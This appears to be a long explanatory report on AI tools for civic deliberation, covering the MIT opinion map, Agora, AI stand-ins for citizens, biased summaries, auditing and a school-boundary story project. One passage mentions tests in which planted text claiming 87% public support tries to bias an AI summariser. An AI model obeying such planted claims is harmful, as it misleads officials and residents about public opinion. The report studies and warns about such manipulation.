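The map also prompted users to guess how each interviewee would vote, which is closer to a test of what they learned. The interviewees had already stated their positions in a survey, so the guesses could be scored, but Fulay and colleagues don't report the scores. The scores would also overstate what users learned, because each avatar's place on the screen showed its predicted support. Researchers could run a harder test by giving map users and non-users short biographies of people neither group had encountered and asking how those people would vote.

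### Agora: writing a policy that others could accept

Ravi and colleagues gave students a task in which understanding other people should be useful. In Agora, a student writes a policy and tries to win as much support for it as possible from about 90 people who have already been interviewed by an AI.

The student might enter "Raise the minimum wage to $20" and press "Calculate". The software predicts each interviewee's support for the policy, as in the MIT system, and the avatars move to match. When the student clicks on an avatar, the software plays 60 to 90 seconds of that person's recorded experiences and reasons, with a short written summary. The student can then revise the policy, perhaps by adding help for small businesses, and see which avatars move. The software chooses new recordings to fit each revision.

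In the experiment, 44 university students with an average age of 19 wrote policies on the minimum wage and on domestic versus foreign hiring. The researchers randomly gave some of them the full tool. The others could write, revise and watch the support figures change, but in place of stories they saw generic icons that they couldn't open. The experiment therefore compared seeing support figures alone with seeing them alongside stories, which the MIT map experiment did not do.

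Students with the full tool rated their understanding of others at 5.60 out of 7, against 4.72 in the comparison group, a difference of 0.82 standard deviations (p = .032). They also gave higher ratings for problem-solving, interest, feedback and weighing up arguments privately, but chance could explain those differences. The questions about understanding others again gave the full tool an advantage, because one asked whether students understood why their proposals had gained more or less support, and the comparison group had received no reasons.

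The policies themselves are better evidence, because they show what students did with what they heard. Ravi and colleagues scored every version with this formula:

Q = V × (S/3 + J/2 + P) / 3

V is 1 for a genuine policy statement and 0 for nonsense. S measures how specific the policy is, from 0 to 3, and J measures how well it is justified, from 0 to 2. P is 1 if the text mentions competing needs or views, and 0 otherwise. "Raise the minimum wage to $15" is a genuine policy statement (V = 1) and fairly specific (S = 2), but it gives no reasons (J = 0) and mentions no competing needs or views (P = 0), so it scores 0.22. If the student adds support for small businesses that can't afford the increase, P becomes 1 and the score rises to at least 0.56.

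On average, students with the stories took competing concerns into account in about 59% of versions, compared with about 31% for students without them. This difference remained significant after correction for the number of tests (p = .01). Overall quality averaged 0.46 with the stories and 0.35 without them, a difference just short of significance (p = .053). About four fifths of that difference came from acknowledging other views. The stories hardly changed how specific the policies were or how well students justified them.

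Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the scoring. It agreed closely with two human coders on 12 statements, but the coders had refined their instructions using those same statements, so agreement on the other statements may have been lower.

### Popular policies and good ones

The better policies weren't more popular. Predicted support started near 50% in both groups and ended at roughly 70–75% in both.

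The two groups seem to have reached that result in different ways. A student with the full tool kept "tally marks on what are the biggest concerns" and tried to address them. Another wrote a tiered plan with a higher minimum for first responders after hearing people worry about pay for skilled work. In the comparison group, one student described adding words that "mask the meaning of the statement itself". Another participant without access to the stories felt like "a data analyst trying to maximize my numbers".

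So a policy with 75% support may address people's objections, or it may be too vague to provoke any. Ruth and an underpaid cleaner might both support "Wages should be fair and suit local conditions" until someone has to set an actual wage. A city that ranked residents' proposals only by predicted support would reward such vague wording. Ravi and colleagues also rewarded it by paying a $50 bonus to the students whose policies were most popular. They suggest giving students feedback on quality as well.

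However, a model predicted the support for each policy, and no real voters rated them. One student added an explicit subsidy for small businesses and complained that the model "acted like it never existed". If the model underestimates how much concrete concessions increase support, real people might have preferred the policies of students who had heard the stories.

The equal support is also weak evidence on whether stories help people predict one another's reactions, because students without stories could find out what worked by trial and error, using the score that changed after each revision. Stories would be more likely to make a difference if the score were hidden and students had to predict which interviewees a change would win over.

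### Knowing more facts

Some Agora students learned new facts. One had thought that only the federal government set minimum wages, and found out from the interviews that some states set higher ones. The students also listed the benefits and drawbacks of both policies before and after using the tool. Comparing these lists would give a rough measure of knowledge, but Ravi and colleagues do not report how the lists changed.

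*Beyond the Townhall* (Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) tested memory directly in an urban planning experiment. It asked 200 people to imagine living in a city that planned to replace parking spaces with bike lanes, trees and benches. Everyone received the same facts. About half read them on a web page with pictures, and the rest watched narrated 360-degree videos that tied each fact to a place along the street. Participants then wrote down everything they could remember.

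Those who had watched the videos wrote more than the readers (22.3 words against 15.9, or 0.58 standard deviations) and recalled more numbers correctly. They were also more than twice as likely to remember that the planting would help wildlife by providing vegetation at different heights. But 97% of them approved the project, compared with 95% of the readers, and with approval so high, better memory could hardly have changed the decision. Hausladen and colleagues cite an earlier study of a park design in which headsets helped people recall more, though not more accurately, and made no difference to the result of a ballot in which 1,302 residents voted.

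The experiment tested ways of presenting an official briefing, so it doesn't show that people learn facts from fellow citizens. Recordings might help in a similar way, since a detail like Ruth's closed Saturdays is easier to remember than an employment statistic. But people might also remember the most vivid case and forget how common it is. The videos seem to have made people more favourable as well as better informed. When participants wrote to the imaginary city, 68% of the video group included positive comments, compared with 53% of the readers, although both groups received the same facts.

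The briefing left out the project's cost, as the real city's material had, and 36% of participants afterwards asked an AI assistant about it. Platforms built on personal stories would probably leave similar gaps. For example, Ruth can tell Daniel how higher wages affected her opening hours, but not how a $30 minimum wage would affect employment across the country.

A written summary from a mini-public can fill some of these gaps. Researchers in Finland gave adults in Lapland either a citizens' jury's statement on forest use or a news story about the jury. According to the University of Turku's *Citizens’ Jury Statement Increased Readers’ Knowledge of the Issue*, people who read the statement learned from it, while the news story generally did not increase knowledge and reinforced some false beliefs. *Deliberative mini-publics facilitating voter knowledge and judgement* also cites several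 studies in which Citizens' Initiative Reviews improved voters' knowledge. In these reviews, a small panel studies a ballot measure and writes a statement for other voters. No study has tested whether adding residents' recordings to such a statement would help readers learn more.

Gains in knowledge can also fade before people vote. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly gave California voters either a chatbot or an ordinary digital guide to the state's November 2024 ballot measures. The chatbot helped people answer in-depth questions. Hausladen and colleagues note that this advantage had disappeared a week later, both on the quiz and in the quality of people's written reasoning. Even a factual test straight after the MIT map could therefore have overstated what people would still know when they voted.

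### Changing positions

Fulay and colleagues asked participants about the three policies before and after the process. The map's estimated effect on average support was 0.10 standard deviations (90% interval −0.07 to 0.28, p = .32). On the minimum wage, the estimate was 0.01 points, so the stories didn't shift average support.

Some participants may still have changed their views. Participants always saw a crowd that leaned against their own vote. If the crowd swayed them, supporters would have become less favourable and opponents more favourable, partly cancelling out in the average. Strong conformity would probably still have shown up on the minimum wage, because supporters seem to have outnumbered opponents there, but a smaller shift could have gone unnoticed. Measuring how far each person moved towards the crowd would settle this with the existing data.

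There are some signs that participants learned from one another. Map users were more likely to say their beliefs had changed, by 0.32 standard deviations, though the evidence is weak (p = .08). They were also less likely to say there were no good arguments against their own position. This drop appeared on all three topics but was not statistically significant on any of them after adjusting for the number of questions. One participant reconsidered a "hire locals first" position after a healthcare worker described staff shortages. Another understood the other side better but added, "I still disagree".

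Participants may have been reluctant to change their positions because they had only just voted and written down their reasons. Fulay and colleagues think openness to other perspectives should come before persuasion, and they were not trying to persuade anyone. A platform that shifted opinions by itself would give its operators a worrying amount of power.

Opinions moved much more in an online Deliberative Poll on climate and energy. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2025) studied 962 Americans who discussed the subject by video in groups of about ten, with automated moderation. Participants received balanced briefing materials and questioned panels of experts. A comparison sample of 661 people only answered the surveys.

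Between August and September 2021, participants' average position changed on 66 of 72 policy questions. On 22 of 27 questions that sharply divided the parties, the change differed significantly from that in the comparison sample. Most shifts were towards more action on climate change, and the largest were among people who were most sceptical at the start. On many issues, Republican support rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear power plants.

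Participants also scored higher on a scale of climate knowledge. Their beliefs changed too, but one of the statements used to measure beliefs was that rising temperatures will threaten human life within a century unless people act. Agreeing with a prediction like that is closer to holding an opinion than to knowing a fact.

Participants in Finland also changed their opinions after discussion. Sitra's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament* reports that they became more supportive of liberal drug policy and less supportive of cutting fuel taxes. This happened both in person and online, whether the online moderator was human or automated.

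More time, factual material and the chance to question one another could explain why these participants changed their positions and the MIT participants didn't. Stories alone may make opposing views easier to understand without giving people enough reason to adopt them.

### Votes a year later

Fishkin and colleagues surveyed both groups again in October 2022, shortly before the US midterm elections. They asked which party people wanted to control Congress and how important climate change was to their vote.

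Taking part had no strong direct effect on party preference. But participants who considered climate more important were much more likely to prefer Democratic control, a relationship that hardly appeared in the comparison sample. Compared with similar people who hadn't deliberated, participants who rated climate as most important were about 10% more likely to prefer Democratic control, and those who gave it no importance were 23% less likely.

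The researchers conclude that deliberation helped people connect their views on an issue with their choice of party. As a check, they repeated the analysis with crime, which participants had not discussed. How important people considered crime was linked to their party preference in the same way in both groups.

But the result could also arise without anyone changing how they chose a party. If the discussions convinced many moderate voters that climate change was important, the participants who still thought it unimportant a year later would be mostly firm sceptics, who probably preferred Republican control from the start. Comparing them with everyone in the other sample who considered climate change unimportant would produce a large gap. The crime comparison can't rule this out, because there was no reason to expect the discussions to change who cared about crime.

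In a further analysis, the discussions' effects on worry, beliefs and knowledge were fairly consistently linked to how much weight people gave climate in 2022, but mostly not to which party they preferred. The better-supported conclusion is that a weekend of discussion could make an issue matter more to people a year later. All these findings rely on what people said, since the researchers didn't see anyone's ballot.

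Information from an AI may have a similar effect closer to an election. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes research in which participants who learned from an AI reported a closer match between their policy preferences and their chosen candidates than people who used their usual sources. This match is also self-reported, and the participants were not learning from other voters.

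### Should people hear others before they vote?

Several MIT participants had voted before they opened the map and wanted to vote again. One said, "I might change some of my answers... not dramatically", and another felt the other speakers were starting to "sway my opinion". A participant who never saw the map wanted dialogue before the vote because the issues weren't "black and white".

There is a good case for letting people hear one another's views before they vote. A voter who learns only afterwards that a proposal would hurt people she hadn't thought about can't change her vote. Agora students could act on what they heard, and their policies took more account of other people as a result.

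Modest changes in votes could also affect a close result. Suppose a proposal has 52% support, and after hearing the stories, 10% of supporters and 5% of opponents switch sides. Support falls by 2.8 percentage points to 49.2%, and the proposal fails. An experiment as small as MIT's could easily miss a change of that size.

The main objection is that people may follow the crowd. If 101 voters judge a factual question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If everyone copies the first voter, the vote will be unanimous and look more convincing, but it will be right only 60% of the time, no more often than a single voter.

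Jan Lorenz and co-authors showed a milder version of this in 2011, in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They asked 144 people to estimate facts over five rounds. Some could see other people's answers between rounds. Their estimates moved closer together and they grew more confident, but the group did not become more accurate.

Later experiments show that influence can make groups more accurate under some conditions. In 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found that groups became more accurate when people saw the estimates of a few others in a network where nobody had outsized influence. The less accurate members tended to revise their answers most. In 2018, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked more than 5,000 people to answer general-knowledge questions alone and then discuss some of them in groups of five. The average of the groups' agreed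 answers was more accurate than the average of the individual answers.

These experiments used questions with correct answers. A vote on the minimum wage depends partly on facts, such as how many jobs would be lost, and partly on how much people care about low pay or small businesses, which has no correct answer. If a voter simply follows the majority, the city also loses information about what she wants.

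The risk of conformity comes mainly from tallies. If Daniel learns that 70% of residents oppose a proposal, he can follow them without knowing any of their reasons. Hearing why Ruth opposes it gives him a reason to weigh, even if he doesn't know how many people agree with her. The MIT map shows tallies and reasons at the same time. A city could play the stories before the vote and hide the avatars' positions and the average until voting closes.

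Stories can still influence people in ways that tallies don't, and a moving one may persuade them more than it should. If the tally is hidden, the map could also make a lopsided debate look balanced.

One solution is to let residents vote twice, first privately and then again after hearing the stories without seeing anyone's position. The city would count the second vote and publish both totals to show how much had changed. People might stick with their first answer just to be consistent, but a trial could check for this by having a random half of residents vote only after listening.

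The city could also compare residents whom the software randomly assigned to hear different opponents. If those who heard Ruth switched to "no" much more often than those who heard another opponent, the city would know that the random choice of speakers was affecting the result.

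## How faithfully does the AI represent the people it speaks for?

The MIT map put most interviewees on the correct side of each proposal but would still show about one in six on the wrong side. Choosing whom to display can distort the map much more. By selecting different real people for two versions of the map, the researchers made average support differ by more than 20 points between them, and participants had no way to find out.

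### Sixteen people on the wrong side

Fulay and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 predicted whether people supported a proposal with 82% accuracy. They counted a predicted score above 50 as predicted support, and a survey answer in the top half of the six-point scale as actual support. Accuracy ranged only from 81% to 84% across the proposals. At 82% accuracy, about 16 people on a map of 90 would be on the wrong side.

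These mistakes can make a lopsided debate look closer than it is. Suppose 60 of the 90 support a proposal and the model gets 18% of each side wrong. It records about 11 supporters as opponents but only about five opponents as supporters, so the map shows about 55 in favor and 35 against, a majority of roughly three to two instead of two to one.

Predictions correlated with survey answers at 0.72 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the correlation ranged from 0.61 to 0.79 across the proposals. The average error was 17 points out of 100. An error of that size could easily move someone from 45 to 62 but would leave a firm opponent like Ruth, at 20, on the correct side.

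The average error of 17 points may understate the problem because it leaves out any constant error. To compare answers on a six-point scale with scores on a 100-point scale, the researchers fitted a line relating the two and measured how far the predictions fell from it. If GPT-4.1 had scored everybody 10 points too low, the average error would still be 17 points, but the dashed line showing the crowd's average support would be 10 points too low.

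GPT-4.1 also had an easy task, because it was mostly reading opinions that people had stated. The interviewer had asked them whether they had concerns about a $30 minimum wage and whether race or gender should count in hiring. Fulay and colleagues don't report how accurate it would have been to guess the same answer for everyone. If 75% of interviewees supported the $30 minimum wage, guessing "support" every time would be right 75% of the time.

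However, some of the 18% may come from people answering inconsistently. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes AI "twins" built from surveys of 2,058 Americans. The twins gave the same answer as the real person about 72% of the time. That was 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers, which implies that people repeated themselves only about 82% of the time. If an interviewee ticked "slightly agree" and then changed her mind as she talked, the mismatch counts as an error in the MIT figures even if the model understood her correctly.

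### Would a newer model do better?

OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-4.1, but a better model can't recover what an interviewee never revealed.

Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had an AI interview 46 adults in writing for about an hour. The questions covered ten general areas of psychology. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer, and GPT-5 tried to predict their choices:

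| What the prediction used | Correct |
|---|---|
| The full interview | 40.0% |
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| The most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

The interview made no measurable difference. The team then had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, examine GPT-5's mistakes on the multiple-choice questions. For 85% of the mistakes, it found nothing in the transcript that favored the person's actual choice over the alternatives.

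These percentages can't be compared directly with the MIT team's 82%, because most of the dilemmas offered more than two answers. But they suggest that the MIT predictions worked largely because the interviewer had asked about the proposals. General interviews do reveal some information about political attitudes. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* reports that simulations Park and colleagues built from two-hour interviews matched people's answers to a major social survey 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later.

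A city would run into this limit if it changed a proposal after the interviews, for example by adding a tax credit for small shops to a minimum wage plan. Unless Ruth had mentioned taxes in her interview, the model would have to guess her view of the credit.

In Agora, such a guess could go wrong because of how the model is told to score proposals. Ravi and colleagues tell it to return zero if a proposal has nothing to do with the interview. Zero also means total disagreement, so unless the software filters out these scores, someone who never discussed the subject would appear completely opposed to the proposal.

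People's views on local questions may be harder for an AI to predict than their views on national ones. In Taiwanese survey data, *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that language models were best at predicting attitudes closely tied to party loyalty, such as which party is competent, and worse at predicting personal judgements. A person's party predicts her view of the minimum wage much better than it predicts where she wants a new library.

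### Real people, false crowd

Because the researchers needed every participant to lose, they prepared two crowds for each proposal, one leaning each way. These are the average levels of support on the maps:

| Proposal | Shown to supporters, who were told it failed | Shown to opponents, who were told it passed |
|---|---|---|
| $30 minimum wage | 41.1 | 63.3 |
| Prioritise domestic applicants | 44.0 | 67.8 |
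| Use race and gender in hiring | 31.8 | 54.7 |

The averages in each pair are for the same interviewees answering the same question, yet they differ by 22 to 24 points. Random model errors alone would typically move an average of 90 scores by only about 2 points.

A short formula gives the weights that pull a crowd's average to the researchers' target, as long as no weight would fall below zero:

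weight = 1/n + (target − average) × (support − average) / D

Here n is the number of people, and D is the sum of people's squared distances from the average. When the target is below the average, each extra point of support lowers a person's weight by the same amount.

As an illustration, take five people with predicted support of 10, 30, 60, 80 and 90. Their average is 54, and D is 4,520. To bring the average down to 40, the formula takes 14/4,520, or about 0.3 percentage points, off a person's weight for every point they are above 54, and adds the same amount for every point below:

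| Predicted support | Equal weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 34% |
| 30 | 20% | 27% |
| 60 | 20% | 18% |
| 80 | 20% | 12% |
| 90 | 20% | 9% |
| **Average support** | **54** | **40** |

The strongest opponent is now nearly four times as likely to appear as the strongest supporter. The crowd shifts from narrowly favouring the proposal to opposing it, although nobody's words or scores have changed.

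Skewed opinion may not fully explain why the researchers missed their targets of 25 and 75. Weighting alone could have reached 25 if at least one person scored below it. But if each interviewee could appear only once on a map, the software would have run out of strong opponents.

Participants had almost no chance of noticing the selection. When they clicked on an avatar, they heard a real person whose story usually fitted the score. The three featured speakers always came from the low, middle and high parts of the scale, whichever way the crowd leaned, so the guided part of the visit looked balanced. An interviewee could find her avatar and confirm that her recording was genuine. The result also agreed with the map. The only evidence of the selection was the missing people, and participants had no list of everyone interviewed.

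Two participants who had voted differently could have discovered the problem by comparing screens, but a dishonest city could prevent that by showing everyone the same biased map.

### What a summary leaves out

A written summary involves similar choices, because the model has to decide which opinions to include. In 2023, Christopher Small and colleagues explored using language models to write summaries for Polis, an online system that maps opinion from short statements and votes. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) cites their work on the risk that summaries neglect minority views, and tests 18 later models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

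In one test, 1,000 Americans gave their opinions on tariffs and said whether they thought most people in the country would disagree with them. Each model summarised the opinions. A smaller model, trained on thousands of human ratings, scored how well the summary captured each person's view, from 0 to 1.

All the models represented self-described minorities less well. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs but was only about 0.02 on an open question about how AI changes people's lives. When the researchers split opinions at random, the groups differed by just 0.001 to 0.002. The gap on tariffs was larger than the 0.07 difference in overall quality between the best and worst of the 18 models, so switching to a better model may not be enough to fix the problem.

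People who felt they were in the minority often wrote vaguely, for example that more data was needed, which may partly explain their lower scores. But the researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, and summaries represented those less well too, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. Fewer than 10% of people were in both groups. The scoring model is imperfect, and its scores have a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings.

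The AI can also overrepresent minority views. Tessler and colleagues describe the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements of common ground. Its first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the versions revised after participants' criticism gave minority views too much weight. A city would therefore need to test every stage of its own process.

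A model can correctly identify which side people are on without giving a good account of their reasons. In *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026), four models analysed 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what shops must stock to accept food stamps. On average, each model correctly identified support or opposition 93% to 96% of the time. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 sorted the comments into about 235 themes, while the other two models found about 140 and 160. An official's idea of the public's main arguments could therefore depend on which model the agency used.

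Some of these differences are only in wording, as when one model writes "cost" and another writes "expense". The deepest disagreements no longer appeared when all four models were given the same 17 expert-written categories, but Najera and colleagues conclude that the list hid the disagreements without resolving them.

Fulay and colleagues checked the side the model assigned to each person, but they report no similar check of its short biographies, summaries or choice of passages. Listeners can compare a summary with the recorded passages, but not with the rest of the 45-minute interview.

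Participants may also try to bias a summary. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) includes tests with planted text claiming, for example, that 87% of the public supports a policy and that opposing views need no further consideration. A participant could make the same claims aloud in an interview.

### AI stand-ins for citizens

In 2025, Daniel Jarrett and colleagues tested whether an AI could take part in a consensus-finding exercise on a person's behalf. They trained language models to act as "digital representatives" and judged each one by whether the process reached an outcome equivalent to the one the person's own participation would have produced.

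That standard is reasonable for forecasting what a group will decide, but less so for representing its members. If one stand-in wrongly votes yes and another wrongly votes no, the total is still correct, though two citizens have been misrepresented.

AI stand-ins built from a general description of a person predict that person's choices poorly. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) had nine language models repeat 39,820 choices that 1,991 Chilean adults had made between policy proposals. The models matched the real person's choice 51% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On a subset of these choices, picking the more popular proposal was right 68% of the time, compared with 53% to 61% for the models.

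Swapping the order of the two proposals changed 17% to 31% of the models' choices in Chile. The simulated citizens were also far too alike. In tests in Chile, France and Brazil, their positions on a map of preferences varied only 0.4% to 10.5% as much as those of real people. A map built from them would show people clustered together, with few of the unusual opinions a participant might learn from.

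That research used models that anyone can download, and stronger ones may do better. But *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) found related problems with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. US agencies must invite comments before finalising many regulations, and the researchers asked models to comment on 558 sets of proposals that had already received real comments. Only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched something a real commenter had said.

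The differences were greatest where people objected or drew on their own lives. Human commenters opposed proposals outright in 30.4% of their claims, compared with 5.1% for GPT-5-mini. They argued from experience in 5.8%, compared with 0.8% for the model. An AI stand-in would therefore leave out much of what the MIT map is designed to share.

The models also agreed with some groups more often than others. When GPT-5-mini and a real commenter addressed the same point, the model agreed with government bodies 65% of the time and with labour unions 48% of the time. About three quarters of the unions' claims were about safety, compared with only 6% of the models' claims. Other human commenters also tended to disagree with unions, but less often than the models did. Telling the models to write as particular groups, including unions, did little to fix this.

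Using AI to stand in for people is easier to defend when its role is more limited. The Habermas Machine predicts how each participant would rank several draft statements, uses those rankings to hold a simulated election, and shows participants the winning statement. They can then criticise it in their own words, so if the predictions are wrong, they can at least object before the process ends.

### Would anyone catch a misleading map?

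Valtenbergs and Östling, who reviewed 27 online deliberation platforms in *AI in Deliberative Democracy*, warn that AI may weaken users' control and trust if it groups or summarises opinions in ways they can't inspect. The MIT system offers some protection against this, but mainly against mistakes about individuals.

The "Disagree with prediction?" control could fix many of the 16 errors, but only if interviewees come back and look at the map. In the experiment, 48 of the 90 interviewees never saw it. The control also can't show who is missing from the crowd. A city could avoid most of these errors by asking people for their position and plotting the answer. It would then need predictions only for proposals written after the interviews, and could ask interviewees to confirm those predictions.

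Links to original recordings let readers check whether the AI has invented or altered words. One MIT participant worried that the AI might "change my words", and another wanted to check its output against transcripts. Readers can't make this check if a link leads to the wrong source, as some of StoryBuilder's citations did.

Even correct links can lead people to trust claims that the linked material doesn't support. One MIT participant stopped doubting the invented vote percentages after hearing their own genuine recording.

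Published selection rules deal with this problem more directly. A city could promise to show every interviewee, or a random sample if there are too many. It could also publish how many people it interviewed, how many it showed and the average support in each group. Suppose a map shows a random sample of 40 out of 90 interviewees, and their scores have a standard deviation of 25 points. The average score of those 40 should usually be within about 6 points of the average for all 90. A gap of 14 points, like the one in the five-person illustration, would need explaining.

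Residents would still have to trust that the city had followed its rules and published the true figures. An outside auditor with access to all the interviews could repeat the selection and check the figures. The auditor could also score everyone with a second model and have a person listen to the interviews where the two scores differed, which is close to what Najera and colleagues recommend for public comments. If the scores differed for 16 of the 90 people, listening to those interviews in full would take 12 hours, which is manageable for a city.

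The listener should begin without seeing the models' answers. In Najera and colleagues' research, a human reader who revised labels after seeing the models' suggestions often added ideas that none of the models had produced. Tessler and colleagues also argue for continued monitoring while a system is in use. A single audit before launch could miss problems that appear later, for example when a supplier updates its model.

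### The cost of sharing a real voice

Auditors need the full recordings and listeners need at least part of them, so interviewees give up some privacy with either safeguard. The MIT participants had to agree that other participants could hear their audio. Those listeners were mostly strangers from across the United States. In a single city, listeners could include an interviewee's boss, landlord or former husband.

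Fulay and colleagues suggest disguising speakers' voices in future versions of the map. This would only partly protect Ruth, because her neighbours would still recognise the owner of a small laundry with five employees that stopped opening on Saturdays. Removing those details would protect her, but it would also remove much of what makes her story persuasive.

A disguised voice is also weaker proof that a real person spoke, because software produced the sound. Fulay and colleagues suggest watermarks and labels showing where a recording came from. An auditor could keep the original and confirm that the disguised version matches it, without making Ruth's voice public.

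Interviews can reveal more than people intend. In Su and colleagues' experiment, the transcripts were of little use to GPT-5 for inferring people's choices but more useful for guessing their personalities. With the transcripts, it named the self-reported personality type of 54% of participants within two guesses, up from 33%. A city that keeps full transcripts would therefore be storing material that an employer or advertiser might want, even if it published only a minute of each interview.

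Residents could listen to their own passages before anyone else does, then choose whether to share them in their real voice, in a disguised voice, as text, or not at all. A worker describing discrimination by her current employer has more reason to choose text or stay silent than a retired manager who thinks hiring is already fair. If many people in her position did so, the voices on the map would come mostly from people with little to lose by being recognised.

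## What happened when public bodies and national projects tried it?

A North Carolina school district published AI-written stories based on residents' experiences while redrawing its school boundaries. Its board later approved new boundaries, but few people had read far into the stories, and nothing suggests that the stories affected the vote. A Kentucky county collected more than a million votes on residents' ideas and is still writing its plan. A national project called We the People had no decision to make.

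### From 2,480 comments to 124 stories

Winston-Salem/Forsyth County Schools has just over 50,000 students. By 2023, the boundaries that decide which school serves each address had barely changed in 30 years. The district then won a federal planning grant, worth $948,688 according to its *Board of Education Wrap-Up*. It wanted to reduce segregation between richer and poorer students and make bus routes more efficient. The idea was highly controversial locally.

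The district collected about 8,400 survey responses and 170 hours of recorded discussion. Researchers divided these into 15,104 quotes totaling about 809,000 words, which would take 54 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Overney and colleagues built StoryBuilder to tell residents and officials what the community was saying. For source material, they used only the 2,480 quotes that described an experience.

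Suppose a mother wrote that her son had waited 50 minutes for a bus and missed breakfast, and that the district neglects families on its outskirts. Her comment would go through five stages:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, separates what happened (the wait and the missed breakfast) from what she takes it to mean (the neglect). The researchers call these scenes and themes.
2. Two larger models list the themes in all the comments. They found 1,048, many of them duplicates, and a researcher cut these to 190 with some help from GPT-4o. Each theme belonged to one of nine topics and to students, staff or parents.
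3. GPT-4o-mini matches each comment to the themes three times, and the software keeps a match only if it appears every time.
4. For each theme, the software picks three to five comments that fit together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet combines them into a composite story told by a single "I", with links to the original comments.
5. Researchers review the drafts. They dropped 66 of the 190, edited 44 and left 80 unchanged, so 124 stories remained.

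The processing cost about $250, not including the reviewers' time. The reviewers rejected a third of the drafts, some for poor quality and others for repeating another story. Several reviewers knew the residents' feedback very well, and another city might not have anyone who does.

Combining several people's comments into one story can mislead readers even if every detail is true. If a story combined the late bus with another family's overcrowded classroom and a third family's long drive to school, its narrator would seem worse off than any of the three real parents. One resident who learned how the stories were made objected that "we've just created an avatar parent". The MIT map avoids this problem because each recording comes from one person.

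The 124 stories cite only 401 of the 2,480 comments, about 16%. Comments from the discussion sessions made up 44% of the material but 62% of the citations, so a spoken comment received about twice as many citations as a written one. This may be because people give more detail when they talk, but it meant that residents who could only fill in the survey were less likely to see their experience in a story.

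The reviewers also tried to balance supportive and critical views on each topic. That was sensible in a heated dispute, but it means the number of stories on each side doesn't show how many residents held each view. One resident found 124 stories too much and would rather have read that "75% of the people said that transportation was an issue".

### Believable stories with unreliable links

The links were supposed to let readers check the AI's work. Six of the authors tested 20 stories, with three of them judging each one. They answered yes or no to six questions, and these are the average shares of "yes" answers:

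| Question | Average |
|---|---|
| Is the story readable? | 0.99 |
| Does the narrator sound believable? | 0.97 |
| Are there citations where they belong? | 0.92 |
| Does the story fit its theme? | 0.88 |
| Is it coherent? | 0.84 |
| Are the citations correct? | 0.55 |

Judges found faulty citations nearly half the time, though with a sample of 20 stories that figure could easily be off by 15 percentage points. The judges also found this question hard. Any two of them agreed only 68% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance alone.

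If a link is wrong, the event may still come from another of the comments behind the story, but a reader who follows the link can't tell whether the AI invented it. To meet the district's deadline, the team checked citations before publication only in some stories, such as those with a surprising claim. The website warned readers about possible errors and let them report any they found. But nearly all the stories sounded right, so few readers are likely to check them.

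### How many people read them

The district launched StorySharer, the website with the stories, in February 2025. It was part of a larger site where residents could comment on proposed boundaries, which the district advertised by email, text message, fliers and social media. Overney and colleagues recorded visits until May:

| What visitors did | Sessions | Share of active sessions |
|---|---|---|
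| Opened the site | 2,183 | |
| Stayed at least three seconds ("active") | 1,675 | 100% |
| Went past the landing page | 550 | 33% |
| Opened a citation | 194 | 12% |
| Rated a story | 56 | 3% |
| Switched to Spanish | 16 | 1% |

Refreshing the page started a new session, so these figures probably overstate the number of people. Even if each of the 550 sessions that went past the landing page came from a different person, that would be only one reader for about every 90 students in the district.

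Overney and colleagues describe the average session length of 6.2 minutes as sustained engagement, but the standard deviation was 60 minutes. Since no session can last less than zero minutes, a few extremely long ones must have pulled the average up. For example, if 132 people each stay for one minute and another leaves the page open for eleven and a half hours, the average is 6.2 minutes and the standard deviation is about 60. The median session length would be much more informative, because a few forgotten browser tabs would hardly affect it.

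The layout also influenced whose stories people saw. The site showed students' stories first under each topic, and these received 5,389 views, compared with 1,265 for parents' stories and 743 for staff's. A city could easily mistake such figures for public interest in students' views.

About 31% of the district's students are Hispanic. Many of their parents read English, but the site had only 16 Spanish-language sessions in four months, which suggests that it hardly reached the parents who don't.

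Visitors to the 56 sessions with ratings left 233 responses. Their median trust rating was 5 out of 5 for parents' stories, 3 for students' and 1 for staff's. Most visitors were probably parents, so they seem to have trusted people like themselves most. The median for stories about diversity was only 1.5, although this was one of the subjects on which residents most needed to understand one another. So few visitors left ratings that a handful of angry or enthusiastic ones could account for these differences. Still, the ratings provide little evidence that the stories built trust between groups.

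### The strongest critics

Overney and colleagues interviewed 21 people, mostly parents and staff. All had volunteered to give the district more feedback, so they were probably more involved than most residents. Each read two stories, one about parents who welcomed rezoning and one about harm to students. Seventeen described the stories or citations as authentic and eight expressed doubts, so some did both. One complained that a story was so generic it could have come from a different district.

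After reading the first story, 12 of the 21 immediately shared an experience of their own. The researchers suggest using stories to start further rounds of discussion. This may work better with an interviewer present, because a request on the website for visitors to share what it had missed received one response in four months.

The interviewees' opinions of the consultation generally matched their opinions of rezoning. Three people, all strongly opposed to the project, made 85% of the critical remarks. They also talked least about the stories. One said that officials listen to complaints and then "throw them in a closet". Another had agreed to the interview because the researcher was "gonna write down what I say".

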